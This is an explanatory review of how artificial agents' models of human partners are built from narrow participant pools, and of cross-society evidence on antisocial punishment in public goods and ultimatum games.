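# Narrow human samples and the punishment of cooperators in agents' models of human partners

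## What are partner models, WEIRD samples and antisocial punishment?

A partner model is an artificial agent's internal prediction of what a human partner will do, given what has happened so far. Agents that bargain with people, share a budget with them or work beside them need one, and researchers have often built these models from the recorded choices of students and online workers in a few countries. People elsewhere do not always behave the same way. In some places, for example, many people will pay to take money away from someone who gave generously to a common project.

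Suppose an agent has learned from such records that generosity is safe, because people fined members who gave little and almost never fined those who gave a lot. The agent joins three people in a new group and gives everything it has. Two of the three pay to fine it. Its model links fines to low contributions, so it predicts that another large gift will draw no fine in the next round. The agent plans soundly from this false prediction and gives everything again, and the same two people fine it again.

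### Partner models

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model generally as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, which may concern its next action, its goals or the broad class of behaviour it belongs to. A prediction about actions can be written as P(a | H), the probability that the partner takes action a after history H. In fictitious play, one of the oldest versions, which dates from 1951, each player predicts the other's next move from the frequencies of their past moves. If a partner has shared in seven rounds out of ten, the player predicts that they will share next time with probability 0.7. This method needs many rounds with the same person. An agent that meets strangers has no such record, so its designers fit a model to other people beforehand and assume that the stranger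 resembles them.

One way to do this is to list what people might care about and then estimate how much they care about each thing. Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, did this for a bargaining game in which two players need coloured tiles to cross a board. One player proposes an exchange of tiles, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. The model gives the responder a utility u, a weighted sum of the responder's own gain from the deal, the two players' joint gain, the responder's lead in final score, and the responder's lead in gains from the trade. The probability of acceptance is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), or one half at u = 0 and about 0.88 at u = 2. Because people differ, the model allows for several types of responder, each with its own weights, and the fitting procedure also estimates how common each type is.

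The weights came from 192 games among 32 people. In a second phase with ten more people, the agent using these weights outperformed human proposers and two computer players built on standard game theory. The model did generalise to people it had not seen, as Gal and colleagues conclude, but those ten took part in the same experiment, so the result does not show whether the model generalises to another population.

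Behavioural cloning trains a neural network, by ordinary supervised learning, to output the action a person took in a given situation, without a theory of the person's motives. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) cloned players of a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup. They had only about 16 usable games for each of five kitchen layouts, all played by workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) with the clone as its partner, and had 60 Mechanical Turk users play with the finished agents. In three layouts, the agent trained with the clone scored higher than agents trained only with other agents, and in the other two it scored about level with the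 best of them. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the clone's quality explains part of the difference between layouts. In two of the five, it was a very poor copy of human play, so the agent was trained for behaviour unlike that of real players.

The third common form is a language model used as a simulated participant. The designer gives the model the rules of the game, the history so far and perhaps a description of a person, then asks for the participant's next move. The designer repeats the question many times and uses the spread of answers as the forecast. This way the designer doesn't need to collect game data, but the answers still depend on the human text and feedback used to train the model, and it is hard to tell from outside whose behaviour they reflect.

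The agent uses the forecast the same way whatever its form. It picks the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming the forecast is right, which game theorists call a best response. Suppose the tile-trading agent can propose a deal worth 120 points to itself, with a predicted 60 per cent chance of acceptance, or one worth 105 with a 90 per cent chance, and that a refusal leaves it with 10. The expected scores are 76 and 95.5, so it proposes the 105-point deal. If people would in fact have accepted the 120-point deal nine times in ten, the agent loses an average of 13.5 points a game, and because it never proposes that deal, it can't discover the error from its own play.

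*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes training a best response to a human model as a popular approach with two problems. A model cloned from players of mixed skill often plays at a middling level. The agent trained with it may also overfit to this fixed partner, finding odd moves that work with the clone but fail with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) still uses the method, including a best response to behavioural cloning among the agents it trains.

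The effect of a wrong forecast depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent benefits when its partner plays worse than expected. Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. When both players receive the same payoff, a partner's mistakes hurt the agent too. In their companion example, the agent expects a perfect partner and 8 points, but gets 1. Payoffs are also shared in their soup kitchen game, so a partner there has nothing to gain by harming the agent. In a game with mixed motives, a partner might.

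### The public goods game

The standard laboratory game for studying cooperation with mixed motives is the public goods game. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran it in 16 participant pools around the world (a participant pool is the set of people from whom one experiment draws its participants, such as the undergraduates of one university). Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who gave nothing. A player who gives g tokens in a group that gives G tokens altogether therefore earns

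20 − g + 0.4 × G.

A player who gives one token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The group receives 1.6 tokens in total, a gain of 0.6. If all four players give everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If all keep everything, each earns 20. If one player free rides by keeping everything while the other three give everything, the free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the three contributors earn 24 each.

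| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

At every step down the table, the player who stops giving gains 12 tokens and the other three lose 8 each. Each player therefore earns the most by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do, but everyone earns less if they all keep their tokens than if they all give.

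The punishment stage begins after the players see one another's contributions. Each player may assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others. A point costs the punisher one token and removes three from the target. All four decide at the same time, and nobody learns who punished them. In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, the same four people played ten rounds together.

A free rider among three full contributors earns 12 tokens more than under full cooperation, so four punishment points cancel that gain and a fifth leaves the free rider worse off than under full cooperation. If each of the three contributors assigns two points, the free rider finishes with 44 − 18 = 26 tokens and the contributors with 22. The contributors are then worse off than if they had not punished, and they recover the money only if the free rider gives more in later rounds.

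The same prices determine the best response of an agent that cares only about its earnings in the current round. Giving one more token costs it 0.6, and each deduction point it receives costs it 3, so giving the extra token raises its earnings only if it lowers the expected number of points by more than 0.2. The agent can get both costs from the rules, but it needs the partner model to predict how punishment changes with contribution. The best response is to give everything if the predicted points drop steeply as contributions rise, and to give nothing if the model predicts the same number of points for high and low contributors.

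### Whom people punish

In an example group, Ana gives 20 tokens, Ben and Chloe give 14 each, and Dan gives 6. Before anyone punishes, Ana has 21.6 tokens, Ben and Chloe have 27.6 each, and Dan has 35.6.

Punishment of free riding means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who gave less than the punisher. Ana spends two tokens to punish Dan, which lowers his earnings to 29.6 and hers to 19.6.

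Antisocial punishment means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. Dan does this when he spends two tokens to punish Ana, which lowers her earnings to 15.6 tokens. Ben would also be punishing antisocially if he fined Chloe, who gave the same amount as he did. Herrmann and colleagues count such cases because the target behaved at least as cooperatively as the punisher. Because the target is always compared with the punisher rather than the group, Ana would be punishing free riding if she fined Ben, who gave less than she did but slightly more than the group's average of 13.5 tokens.

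Other papers define antisocial punishment more narrowly. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, a review of how narrowly the behavioural sciences choose their subjects, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) describe it as aimed at people who gave more than the punisher, which leaves out Ben's fine on Chloe. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) describe it as punishment of those who contribute the most in the group, which would also leave out a fine by Dan on Ben. On the same data, the wider definition of Herrmann and colleagues always gives a count at least as high as either of these.

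Retaliation is punishment given in response to punishment received. Suppose Ana and Ben both fine Dan in the first round. In the second, he raises his contribution to 10 tokens and spends three more to punish Ana, who has again contributed 20. He cannot know that she fined him, but high contributors are the most likely to punish low ones, so she is a reasonable guess.

Dan's fine on Ana is both retaliation and antisocial punishment. The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other. If Ana receives a fine in one round and fines Dan out of anger in the next, she is retaliating, but her punishment isn't antisocial because Dan is a free rider. In the first round nobody has received a fine yet, so a low contributor who pays to punish Ana then must have a motive other than retaliation.

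How much participants can retaliate depends on the experiment's design. *Punishment*, a review, reports that most studies linking the option to punish with higher cooperation prevent the targets from retaliating, for instance by reshuffling the groups after each round. Dan's group stays together, so he has nine more rounds in which to retaliate. A partner model that takes only the current round's contributions as input cannot represent what he does, because he is reacting to the previous round. Albrecht and Stone note more generally that predictions can become very unreliable when a model lacks the factors on which the other agent bases its decisions.

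### WEIRD samples

Henrich and colleagues introduced the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the societies that supply most participants in behavioural research. They cite a count of participants in the leading journals of six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, which found that 96 per cent came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12 per cent of the world's population, and 68 per cent came from the United States alone. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67 per cent of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues judged that participants in experimental economics, the field that includes the public goods game, were not much more diverse.

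They claim that experimental results vary a good deal between populations, and that WEIRD people are frequently outliers, at or near one end of the range. The second claim is more serious for anybody who builds a partner model, because a model fitted to one end of the range will tend to err in the same direction nearly everywhere else. If WEIRD samples sat in the middle of human variation, a model fitted to them would err in opposite directions in different places, and might do tolerably well on average.

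"The weirdest people in the world?" uses the ultimatum game as one of its main examples. A proposer offers a share of a sum of money, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Proposers from industrialised populations, mostly undergraduates, typically offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders often reject offers below about 30 per cent. In some small-scale societies, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them. In almost half of the small-scale societies studied, responders also became more willing to reject offers the further they rose above an even split, which undergraduates do not do. The paper's leading example of a difference among industrialised societies is antisocial punishment, based on the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues.

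Henrich and colleagues expect large similarities between human populations and list several, including the recognition of basic facial expressions. They take no position on whether the differences between populations come from culture, environment or genes. They concede that large comparative projects are rare, and that comparing only two populations cannot show which one is unusual.

In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) accept the criticism of how participants are recruited but question whether economic games reveal deep psychological differences. They argue that people in different places may instead understand the same game as a different situation. An agent will mispredict such people in the public goods game whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters when designers reuse the agent's model for another task, because people who interpret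 one game differently may not interpret the next one differently.

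## Whose behaviour do agents learn from?

Designers can use human behaviour to train an agent, by fitting its partner model to recorded choices, or only to test it, by pairing the finished agent with people to see how well it plays. An agent learns nothing from forty online workers who only test it, though other researchers may copy its training method because of their scores. Checking the claim that agents learn from narrow samples therefore requires finding out, for each study, who took part and how the researchers used their games.

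### The Overcooked recordings

Researchers still use the Overcooked games that Carroll and colleagues recorded on Mechanical Turk for their 2019 study. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that over 700 papers use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. Many of the methods in these papers need no human data for training, because the agent practises with a varied population of artificial agents, but the recordings still serve as a cheap substitute for a person in testing.

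To make this substitute, Carroll and colleagues held back part of the recordings for each kitchen and cloned a second player from it. They called this clone the human proxy and used it in place of an unknown person in simulated tests. Seven years later, Zhang and colleagues cloned players from the same recordings, using 63 trials from the five kitchens for one set of clones and 23 for the set they reserved for evaluation. The kitchen with the fewest recordings supplied nine trials for the first set and three for the second.

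Dividing the data guards against an agent that has memorised the habits of particular players. It can't reveal how the pool as a whole differs from other people, because everyone in both parts played the same game for the same researchers. If people elsewhere shared out the kitchen work differently, neither clone would reflect this, and the agent's score with the proxy would be no lower.

Mechanical Turk has workers in more than one country, so we can't tell where these players lived just from their use of the platform. Their location may matter less here than in most games, since someone who knows the video game may be a better partner than a beginner from any country. Zhang and colleagues asked their own testers for their age, gender and familiarity with Overcooked. An estimate of each tester's skill, taken from the agent's internal state, loosely matched the familiarity they reported.

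### Participants in seven later studies

In five studies, the human participants only tested the agents. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, had 40 people play six rounds of Overcooked, each with a different agent. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) had 25 people play with four agents. Both teams, as well as Zhang and colleagues, who had 73 testers, recruited through Prolific, an online platform that supplies paid research participants. For *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), 130 university students played ten rounds each. You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, recruited 20 people from the "local student community".

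Two studies outside Overcooked built agents from people's recorded choices. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) used a grid navigation game. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which a pedestrian and a driver meet at a crossing.

In the table, "none named" means that the account of recruitment names no country.

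| Study | People | Recruited through | Country | Use of their games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 190 | Mechanical Turk | None named | Built and checked a behaviour model |
| Yu and colleagues | 400 | Mechanical Turk | None named | Tested agents |
| Yang and colleagues | 96 | Channel not named | None named; probably China | Supplied norms and training data |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 | Channel not named | None named; probably China | Tested agents |
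| *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility* | 130 | Universities | None named; probably China | Tested agents |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Prolific | None named | Tested agents |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | Prolific | None named | Tested agents |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 | Prolific | None named | Tested agents |
| You and colleagues | 20 | Local student community | None named; probably South Korea | Tested agents |

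The evidence for where these participants came from is indirect. The 130 students received 50 Chinese yuan each, plus a bonus for reaching a target score. The ethics board of Tsinghua University in Beijing approved the crossing study. You and colleagues work at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, so their local students presumably studied there. Zhang and colleagues paid their online participants 11 US dollars each, but this is weaker evidence because an American laboratory can pay dollars to participants almost anywhere.

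The table covers 998 people from seven studies. Prolific and Mechanical Turk supplied 728 of them, whose countries are unreported, and the other 270 probably took part in China or South Korea. None of the 998 is therefore known to be Western. Much behavioural research uses Western participants, and both platforms are international, but neither fact establishes where the 728 came from. Without that information, a designer can't tell which populations an agent has been tested with. The seven studies aren't a random sample of the field, so the 27 per cent of participants who were probably in East Asia can't be used to estimate that region's share.

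Only 286 of these people supplied data for building agents or behaviour models, and about a third of them, the 96 players of the crossing game, were probably in China. This group of studies therefore fits the premise that each agent learns from one pool of people better than the stronger premise that agents learn from Western behaviour, which is too simple. Each of the three groups of participants in East Asia seems to come from a single country, and two consist of students or people from a student community. The crossing study's sample is broader in other respects, with players aged 18 to 55 and equal numbers of women and men.

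### Testing a model on people from the same pool

Yu and colleagues built a model of human behaviour from the moves of 190 workers. Each worker played 30 games alongside an artificial agent on an eight-by-eight grid. Worker and agent scored only if they reached goals of the same type without colliding. For this first experiment, the researchers told the worker which goal to reach and recorded every move. They trained a neural network on about 136,000 decisions by 152 workers, used data from 19 others to adjust its settings, and tested it on the remaining 19. The network predicted 79 per cent of the last group's moves correctly, compared with 45 per cent for a model that assumed everyone would take the shortest path.

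As with the tile-trading agent, the people in the test came from the same pool as those in the training data. If a model is trained on data from pool A, L(A) is its average prediction error on people from A, and L(B), its transfer error, is its average error on people from another pool, B. Testing the model on new people from A gives an estimate of L(A), and testing more of them makes the estimate more precise. These tests provide information about L(B) only if one assumes that people in A and B behave alike.

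A larger sample from one population doesn't help predict behaviour in a different one. Suppose 5 per cent of players in population A impose fines on high contributors, compared with 30 per cent in population B. An estimate of A's rate will typically be off by about 2 percentage points with a sample of 100 players, and by about 0.2 points with 10,000. Either estimate would be about 25 points too low as a forecast for B.

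In a later experiment, Yu and colleagues recruited 400 workers, again on Mechanical Turk, but this time did not tell them which goal to reach. The network predicted 61 per cent of the workers' moves when given a randomly chosen goal as input, and 73 per cent when the researchers added a model of how people infer the agent's goal. Both figures are below the 79 per cent of the first experiment, which recruited workers in the same way but gave them a different task. If a partner model did worse in a new country, the drop would therefore be evidence of a difference between the populations only if the researchers had kept the task and the instructions constant.

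### What the recorded games leave out

The crossing game of Yang and colleagues involves more conflict. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed, and whoever crosses first earns another 50. A collision leaves the pedestrian with −150 points and the driver with −100. In the study, 96 players completed 3,456 games with one another. The researchers inferred norms of successful coordination from these games and built them into agents, which 24 new players then tested.

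Yang and colleagues call the result human social norms. They checked whether players' scores depended on age or gender and found no significant effect, though age came close (p = 0.051), but they did not compare places. Conventions about who gives way at a crossing could plausibly differ between cities, and a sample that probably comes from one country cannot show whether they do. Recruiting outside the West changes whose habits the agent learns, but if all the players come from one place, the agent may just as easily treat their local habits as universal.

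One of their measures also bears on the punishment of cooperators. At each moment they compute a player's social value orientation, the weight the player gives to the other's payoff relative to their own, as an angle:

θ = arctan(r_o / r_s).

Here r_s is the player's reward, calculated from the player's speed and progress, and r_o is the corresponding reward for the other player. An angle of 0° represents pure self-interest and 90° pure altruism. Both rewards are always positive, so the angle cannot be negative, which would indicate spite. Yang and colleagues justify this by noting that nobody in their game benefits from reducing the other player's reward.

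That is a reasonable choice for traffic, but it would fail in the public goods game. Dan, in the earlier example, pays to fine Ana and gains no tokens in that round from doing so. A driver at the crossing could also act out of spite, ramming the pedestrian on purpose and losing 100 points to make the pedestrian lose 150. The formula would give that driver a small positive angle, much like that of a driver in a hurry, so a partner model that describes people only by this angle cannot distinguish the two.

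The other games offer even less opportunity to punish. In Overcooked and in the grid game, both partners want the same outcome and neither can fine the other. An agent fitted to these records therefore has no examples of people paying to punish, and recruiting players more widely for the same games would not provide any.

### Simulated players in a redistribution game

A project at the AI company DeepMind, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster and colleagues, 2022), used a game much closer to the one in which Herrmann and colleagues measured antisocial punishment. Over ten rounds, players received coins that they could keep or contribute to a public fund. In the unequal version, some players received 10 coins and others received fewer. A redistribution mechanism then divided the fund among the players, and each player's share could depend on what everyone had contributed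 and how much they had started with.

If the mechanism divides the fund equally, whatever each person gave, the game is the ordinary linear public goods game. Koster and colleagues call this rule strict egalitarian. They first measured what people contributed under this rule and two others, called libertarian and liberal egalitarian. They then tested whether an AI system could design a mechanism that people would prefer to all three. They trained the system with simulated players, so its mechanism depends on how those players change their contributions when the payback changes. If people in another population responded differently to the same payback, the system would have optimised its mechanism for players who don't behave like them.

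In this game, a player who resents someone else's share can contribute less in the next round but can't pay to reduce that person's earnings. A model of the players' contributions therefore doesn't predict fines. It could be accurate for every player in the experiment and still not help predict what they would do if a punishment stage were added.

### Psych-101

Psych-101 is by far the largest of these collections, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) assembled it in *Centaur*, transcribed every experiment into ordinary language, and used the transcripts to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They counted only the model's errors on the words that record a human response, so that it would learn the choices rather than the instructions. They trained a small set of added parameters, equal in number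 to 0.15 per cent of the original model's, and left the original parameters unchanged. The resulting model, Centaur, takes a description of an experiment and predicts what a participant will do, so it could serve as a partner model in any game that a designer can describe in words.

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 remains strongly biased towards WEIRD populations. This at least tells a designer which way the sample leans, whereas the smaller studies do not report country. How much the bias matters depends partly on what information the model has about the person it is predicting. Suppose, using the invented figures again, that nine tenths of the training data come from pool A and one tenth from pool B. A model with no information about players' origins would learn the average rate of 7.5 per cent and forecast it for everyone, which is close for A but 22.5 points too low for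 B. If the data recorded each player's origin, the model could in principle learn the two rates separately, though it would have far fewer examples for B.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 per cent, which again measures the error on people from the same pools. They also ran three harder tests that changed the task. The first replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. The second gave participants three options where the closest training experiments had offered two. The third used logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. A model could pass all three and still have a large transfer error, because the researchers did not design them to compare populations.

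Binz and colleagues list the main domains of Psych-101 as decision-making, memory, learning from examples, and tasks in which people learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward. They also tested Centaur on several experiments outside its training data, including one on economic games. Its predictions for those games had to come from whatever carried over from other tasks and from the text on which Meta trained Llama.

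## How much does the punishment of cooperators vary between societies?

The widest comparison so far is the 2008 experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, who recruited 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools across 15 countries, including the United States, Denmark, South Korea, China, Turkey, Greece, Saudi Arabia and Oman. The students played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without one. The rules were the same everywhere, and everyone played for real money.

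The students were similar in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class backgrounds, and mostly did not know one another. Herrmann and colleagues wanted them to be alike because, if they had compared American students with Omani fishermen, differences in age, schooling or income could have been mistaken for differences between countries.

### Fines on low and high contributors

Players everywhere fined free riders. In Boston, they spent an average of 0.96 tokens on fining someone who had given 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens on someone who had given 11 to 20 less. These averages include players who fined nobody. A free rider in a group with three full contributors could therefore expect about eight deduction points, which remove about 25 tokens, more than the 12 gained by free riding.

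Antisocial punishment differed far more from place to place. Boston had the least, followed by Melbourne, Nottingham, St. Gallen and Chengdu. Muscat had the most, followed by Athens, Riyadh, Samara and Minsk. In some student pools, it was as harsh as the punishment of free riding. The ranking doesn't divide neatly between Western and non-Western cities, since Athens had the second most and Chengdu had less than Zurich, Bonn or Copenhagen.

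Herrmann and colleagues tested whether antisocial punishment and punishment of free riding differed between pools. Their regression controlled for the gap between the two players' contributions, the round, and the players' social backgrounds. If the pools did not differ, the test statistic would average about 14. It was 64.9 for antisocial punishment (P < 0.001) and 23.1 for punishment of free riding (P = 0.059). A statistic as large as the second would turn up about six times in a hundred even if the pools were the same. That is weak evidence of a difference, but it doesn't establish that free riders face equal fines everywhere. The contrast with antisocial punishment is still large, so a partner model fitted in Boston would probably be roughly right about fines on free riders in Muscat but badly wrong about fines on contributors.

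### Contributions with and without punishment

The table gives average contributions over ten rounds, out of a possible 20 tokens, for nine of the 16 pools.

| Pool | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
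| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 pools, with at least weak statistical significance. The change in the other five was not significant, so the small drops in Muscat, Riyadh and Athens may be due to chance. Earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe with fixed groups and comparable rules had always found an increase. From those experiments alone, a reader would have had good reason to think that groups reliably cooperate more when members can punish each other.

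The punishment stage also widened the gap between the most and least cooperative pools, from 6.6 tokens to 12.3. Without punishment, contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every pool. They held steady or rose when punishment was possible, though in about half the pools they stayed near their first-round level, which in some places was low.

How much a pool contributes without punishment is a poor predictor of how much it contributes with it. Melbourne gave the least of all 16 pools when nobody could punish, about half as much as Muscat. Once players could punish, Melbourne gave an average of 14.1 tokens and Muscat 9.9. Across all 16 pools, the rank correlation between average contributions with and without punishment is only about 0.3 (1 would mean that the pools ranked in the same order both times). Even if a designer collected games without a punishment stage from all these cities,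 the data would be a poor guide to what students there do when they can fine one another.

Higher contributions don't make a group richer if fines destroy more than the contributions add. When the average player gives c tokens, average earnings before fines are 20 + 0.6c, so the increase in Boston was worth about 5.2 tokens per player per round. Each deduction point destroys four tokens in total, so Boston's groups gained overall only if players assigned fewer than about 1.3 points each per round. In Istanbul, the limit was about a quarter of a point. In Athens, contributions fell, so any fines added to the loss.

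Average earnings in the punishment condition differed by more than 250 percentage points between the richest and poorest pools. Differences in contributions can explain only a small part of this gap. Before fines, the average player earned 30.8 tokens in Boston, which had the highest contributions, and 23.4 in Athens, which had the lowest. Most of the gap must come from the tokens players destroyed by fining one another.

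### The link between antisocial punishment and low cooperation

Herrmann and colleagues found that pools with more antisocial punishment tended to contribute less. Spearman's rank correlation between average antisocial punishment and average contributions in the punishment condition was −0.90, where −1 means that the two rankings are exactly reversed and 0 means that they are unrelated. Boston had the least antisocial punishment and the highest contributions. The rankings weren't exactly reversed, since Muscat had the most antisocial punishment but only the fourth-lowest contributions.

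Antisocial punishment also correlated with how low contributors reacted to fines. For each pool, Herrmann and colleagues estimated how many more tokens a player who had given less than the group's average gave in the next round, per deduction point received. The estimate was positive in 15 of the 16 pools, but significantly so in only 11. Its rank correlation with antisocial punishment was −0.87, so fines tended to raise low contributors' giving less in pools with more antisocial punishment.

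Herrmann and colleagues offer two explanations. Low contributors have less reason to give more if they expect to be fined for giving a lot too. Players may also differ in whether a fine makes them feel ashamed of contributing little. An agent that sees its partner ignore a fine can't tell which explanation applies. Protecting high contributors from fines would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

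A regression on 273 of the 280 groups asks whether the same pattern holds for single groups. It leaves out those whose contributions never varied. If C is the group's average contribution in rounds 2 to 10, C₁ its average in round 1, F its average punishment of free riding and A its average antisocial punishment, the fitted equation is

C = 5.057 + 0.779 × C₁ + 0.521 × F − 2.247 × A.

For a group that starts at 12 tokens and has an F of 1, the equation predicts a contribution in later rounds of 14.9 tokens if there is no antisocial punishment and 12.7 tokens if A is 1. Punishment of free riding is associated with higher contributions, but its coefficient is less than a quarter the size of the one for antisocial punishment.

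Part of this association comes from comparing groups in different cities. When Herrmann and colleagues added a separate constant for each pool, to compare only groups within the same pool, the coefficient for antisocial punishment shrank from −2.247 to −1.256 but remained clearly different from zero. The association therefore also holds between groups of students in the same city, though it is smaller.

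Neither coefficient proves that antisocial punishment causes low contributions. Nobody randomly assigned groups to have more or less of it, and the punishment happened during the same rounds as the contributions it is supposed to explain. A member who resents the others may both give little and fine generous people, in which case resentment causes both. Pools that later spent more on antisocial punishment already gave less in the first round, before anyone in the punishment condition had been fined, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Later fines can't have caused this directly, though players may have expected them.

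*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment using the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers varied the proportion of cooperators and defectors, and a high level of cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the opposite of the relation found between countries. They point out that the comparisons between countries are only correlational, and that antisocial punishment may have reduced cooperation there. This explanation fits the 2008 results, but a two-player game may not be a good guide to groups of four. A more direct test would allow fines on high contributors in some randomly chosen public goods groups and block them in others.

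Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. This finding comes from 16 student pools, which raises the separate problem of how well differences between students represent differences between whole societies.

### Adults in small-scale societies

Anthropologists have long described how particular communities deal with people who break norms, but these accounts rarely allow direct comparison (Molho and colleagues, 2024). In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) had 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents play standard games. The populations included foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, horticulturalists in the Amazon, wage workers in Accra and residents of Missouri, as well as American students for reference. The stake in each game was one day's local wage.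 The researchers left the students out when comparing populations because behaviour in these games keeps changing until people reach their mid-twenties.

In one game, the ultimatum game, responders had to say in advance which of the possible offers they would reject, so the experiment recorded their reaction even to offers that nobody made. Overall, 56.5 per cent rejected an offer of a tenth of the stake, but the figure was below 15 per cent in five populations (the Tsimane, the Shuar, the Samburu, Isanga village and Yasawa) and above 60 per cent in four others. In every population, responders became less likely to reject an offer as it rose from nothing to an even split.

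These differences change which offer earns the proposer the most. Suppose everyone accepts an even split, which leaves the proposer with 50 per cent of the stake. If 15 per cent of responders reject an offer of one-tenth, that offer earns the proposer an average of 0.85 × 90 = 76.5 per cent. If 60 per cent reject it, the average is 36 per cent, and the even split is better. Using the actual rejection rates, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues calculated that a tenth was the most profitable offer in eight populations and a half in two.

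In a second game, a third player watched one person divide money with another and could pay to reduce the divider's earnings. The fine cost the observer 10 per cent of the stake and the divider 30 per cent. About two thirds of observers were willing to fine someone who gave nothing, but the share ranged from around 28 per cent among the Tsimane and the Hadza to over 90 per cent among the Gusii and the Maragoli. Punishment of selfish people thus varied a great deal here, but only modestly among the 16 student pools in the 2008 experiment. The games differed, but the small variation among the students may partly reflect that experiment's choice of similar, educated participants.

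Some responders in six of the 14 non-student populations resisted offers above an even split, and in two populations about half or more would have refused the entire stake. The researchers argue that confusion is unlikely to explain these refusals. They resemble antisocial punishment because they are a hostile response to generosity, but they cost the responder more than the proposer. A responder who rejects 80 per cent of the stake loses that 80 per cent and costs the proposer 20 per cent, while one who rejects the whole stake costs the proposer nothing. In the public goods game, a punisher pays one token to remove three from the target. The refusals show that people in several societies turn down unusual generosity, but not how many of those people would pay to fine a generous partner.

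The experiment also found that differences between populations accounted for 34.4 per cent of the variation in the lowest offer a responder would accept, so roughly two thirds of the variation was among people in the same population. When the researchers left out which population a person belonged to, sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth together explained 15.8 per cent. For the third-party game, the corresponding figures were 38.2 and 11 per cent. An agent given its partner's location would predict better than one given only the partner's age and income, but its predictions about the individual would still be quite uncertain.

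Populations that punished stinginess more also tended to be more generous. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues measured generosity with a dictator game, in which the first player decides how much to give and the second player has no say. In populations where observers required an offer 10 percentage points higher to refrain from punishing, the average gift was about 2 to 3 points higher, depending on the statistical method. Whether a high level of punishment indicates low cooperation therefore depends on whom people punish.

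### Russia, Morocco and Turkey

Gächter and Herrmann (2011), in *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished*, ran public goods experiments with 566 younger and older people from urban and rural Russia. The option to punish did not raise cooperation. They report that an important reason was that players in all four participant pools punished contributors. This extends the 2008 finding beyond undergraduates, at least within one country. It also suggests that people can punish contributors even without a long history in a fixed group, because other researchers class the study among one-shot experiments, in which each group plays only once.

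The strongest reason to doubt that there are stable national differences comes from Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*. They ran one-shot public goods games with students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. Cooperation was lower in Morocco and Turkey, as the earlier results would suggest, but antisocial punishment and the punishment of free riding both differed little between the four groups.

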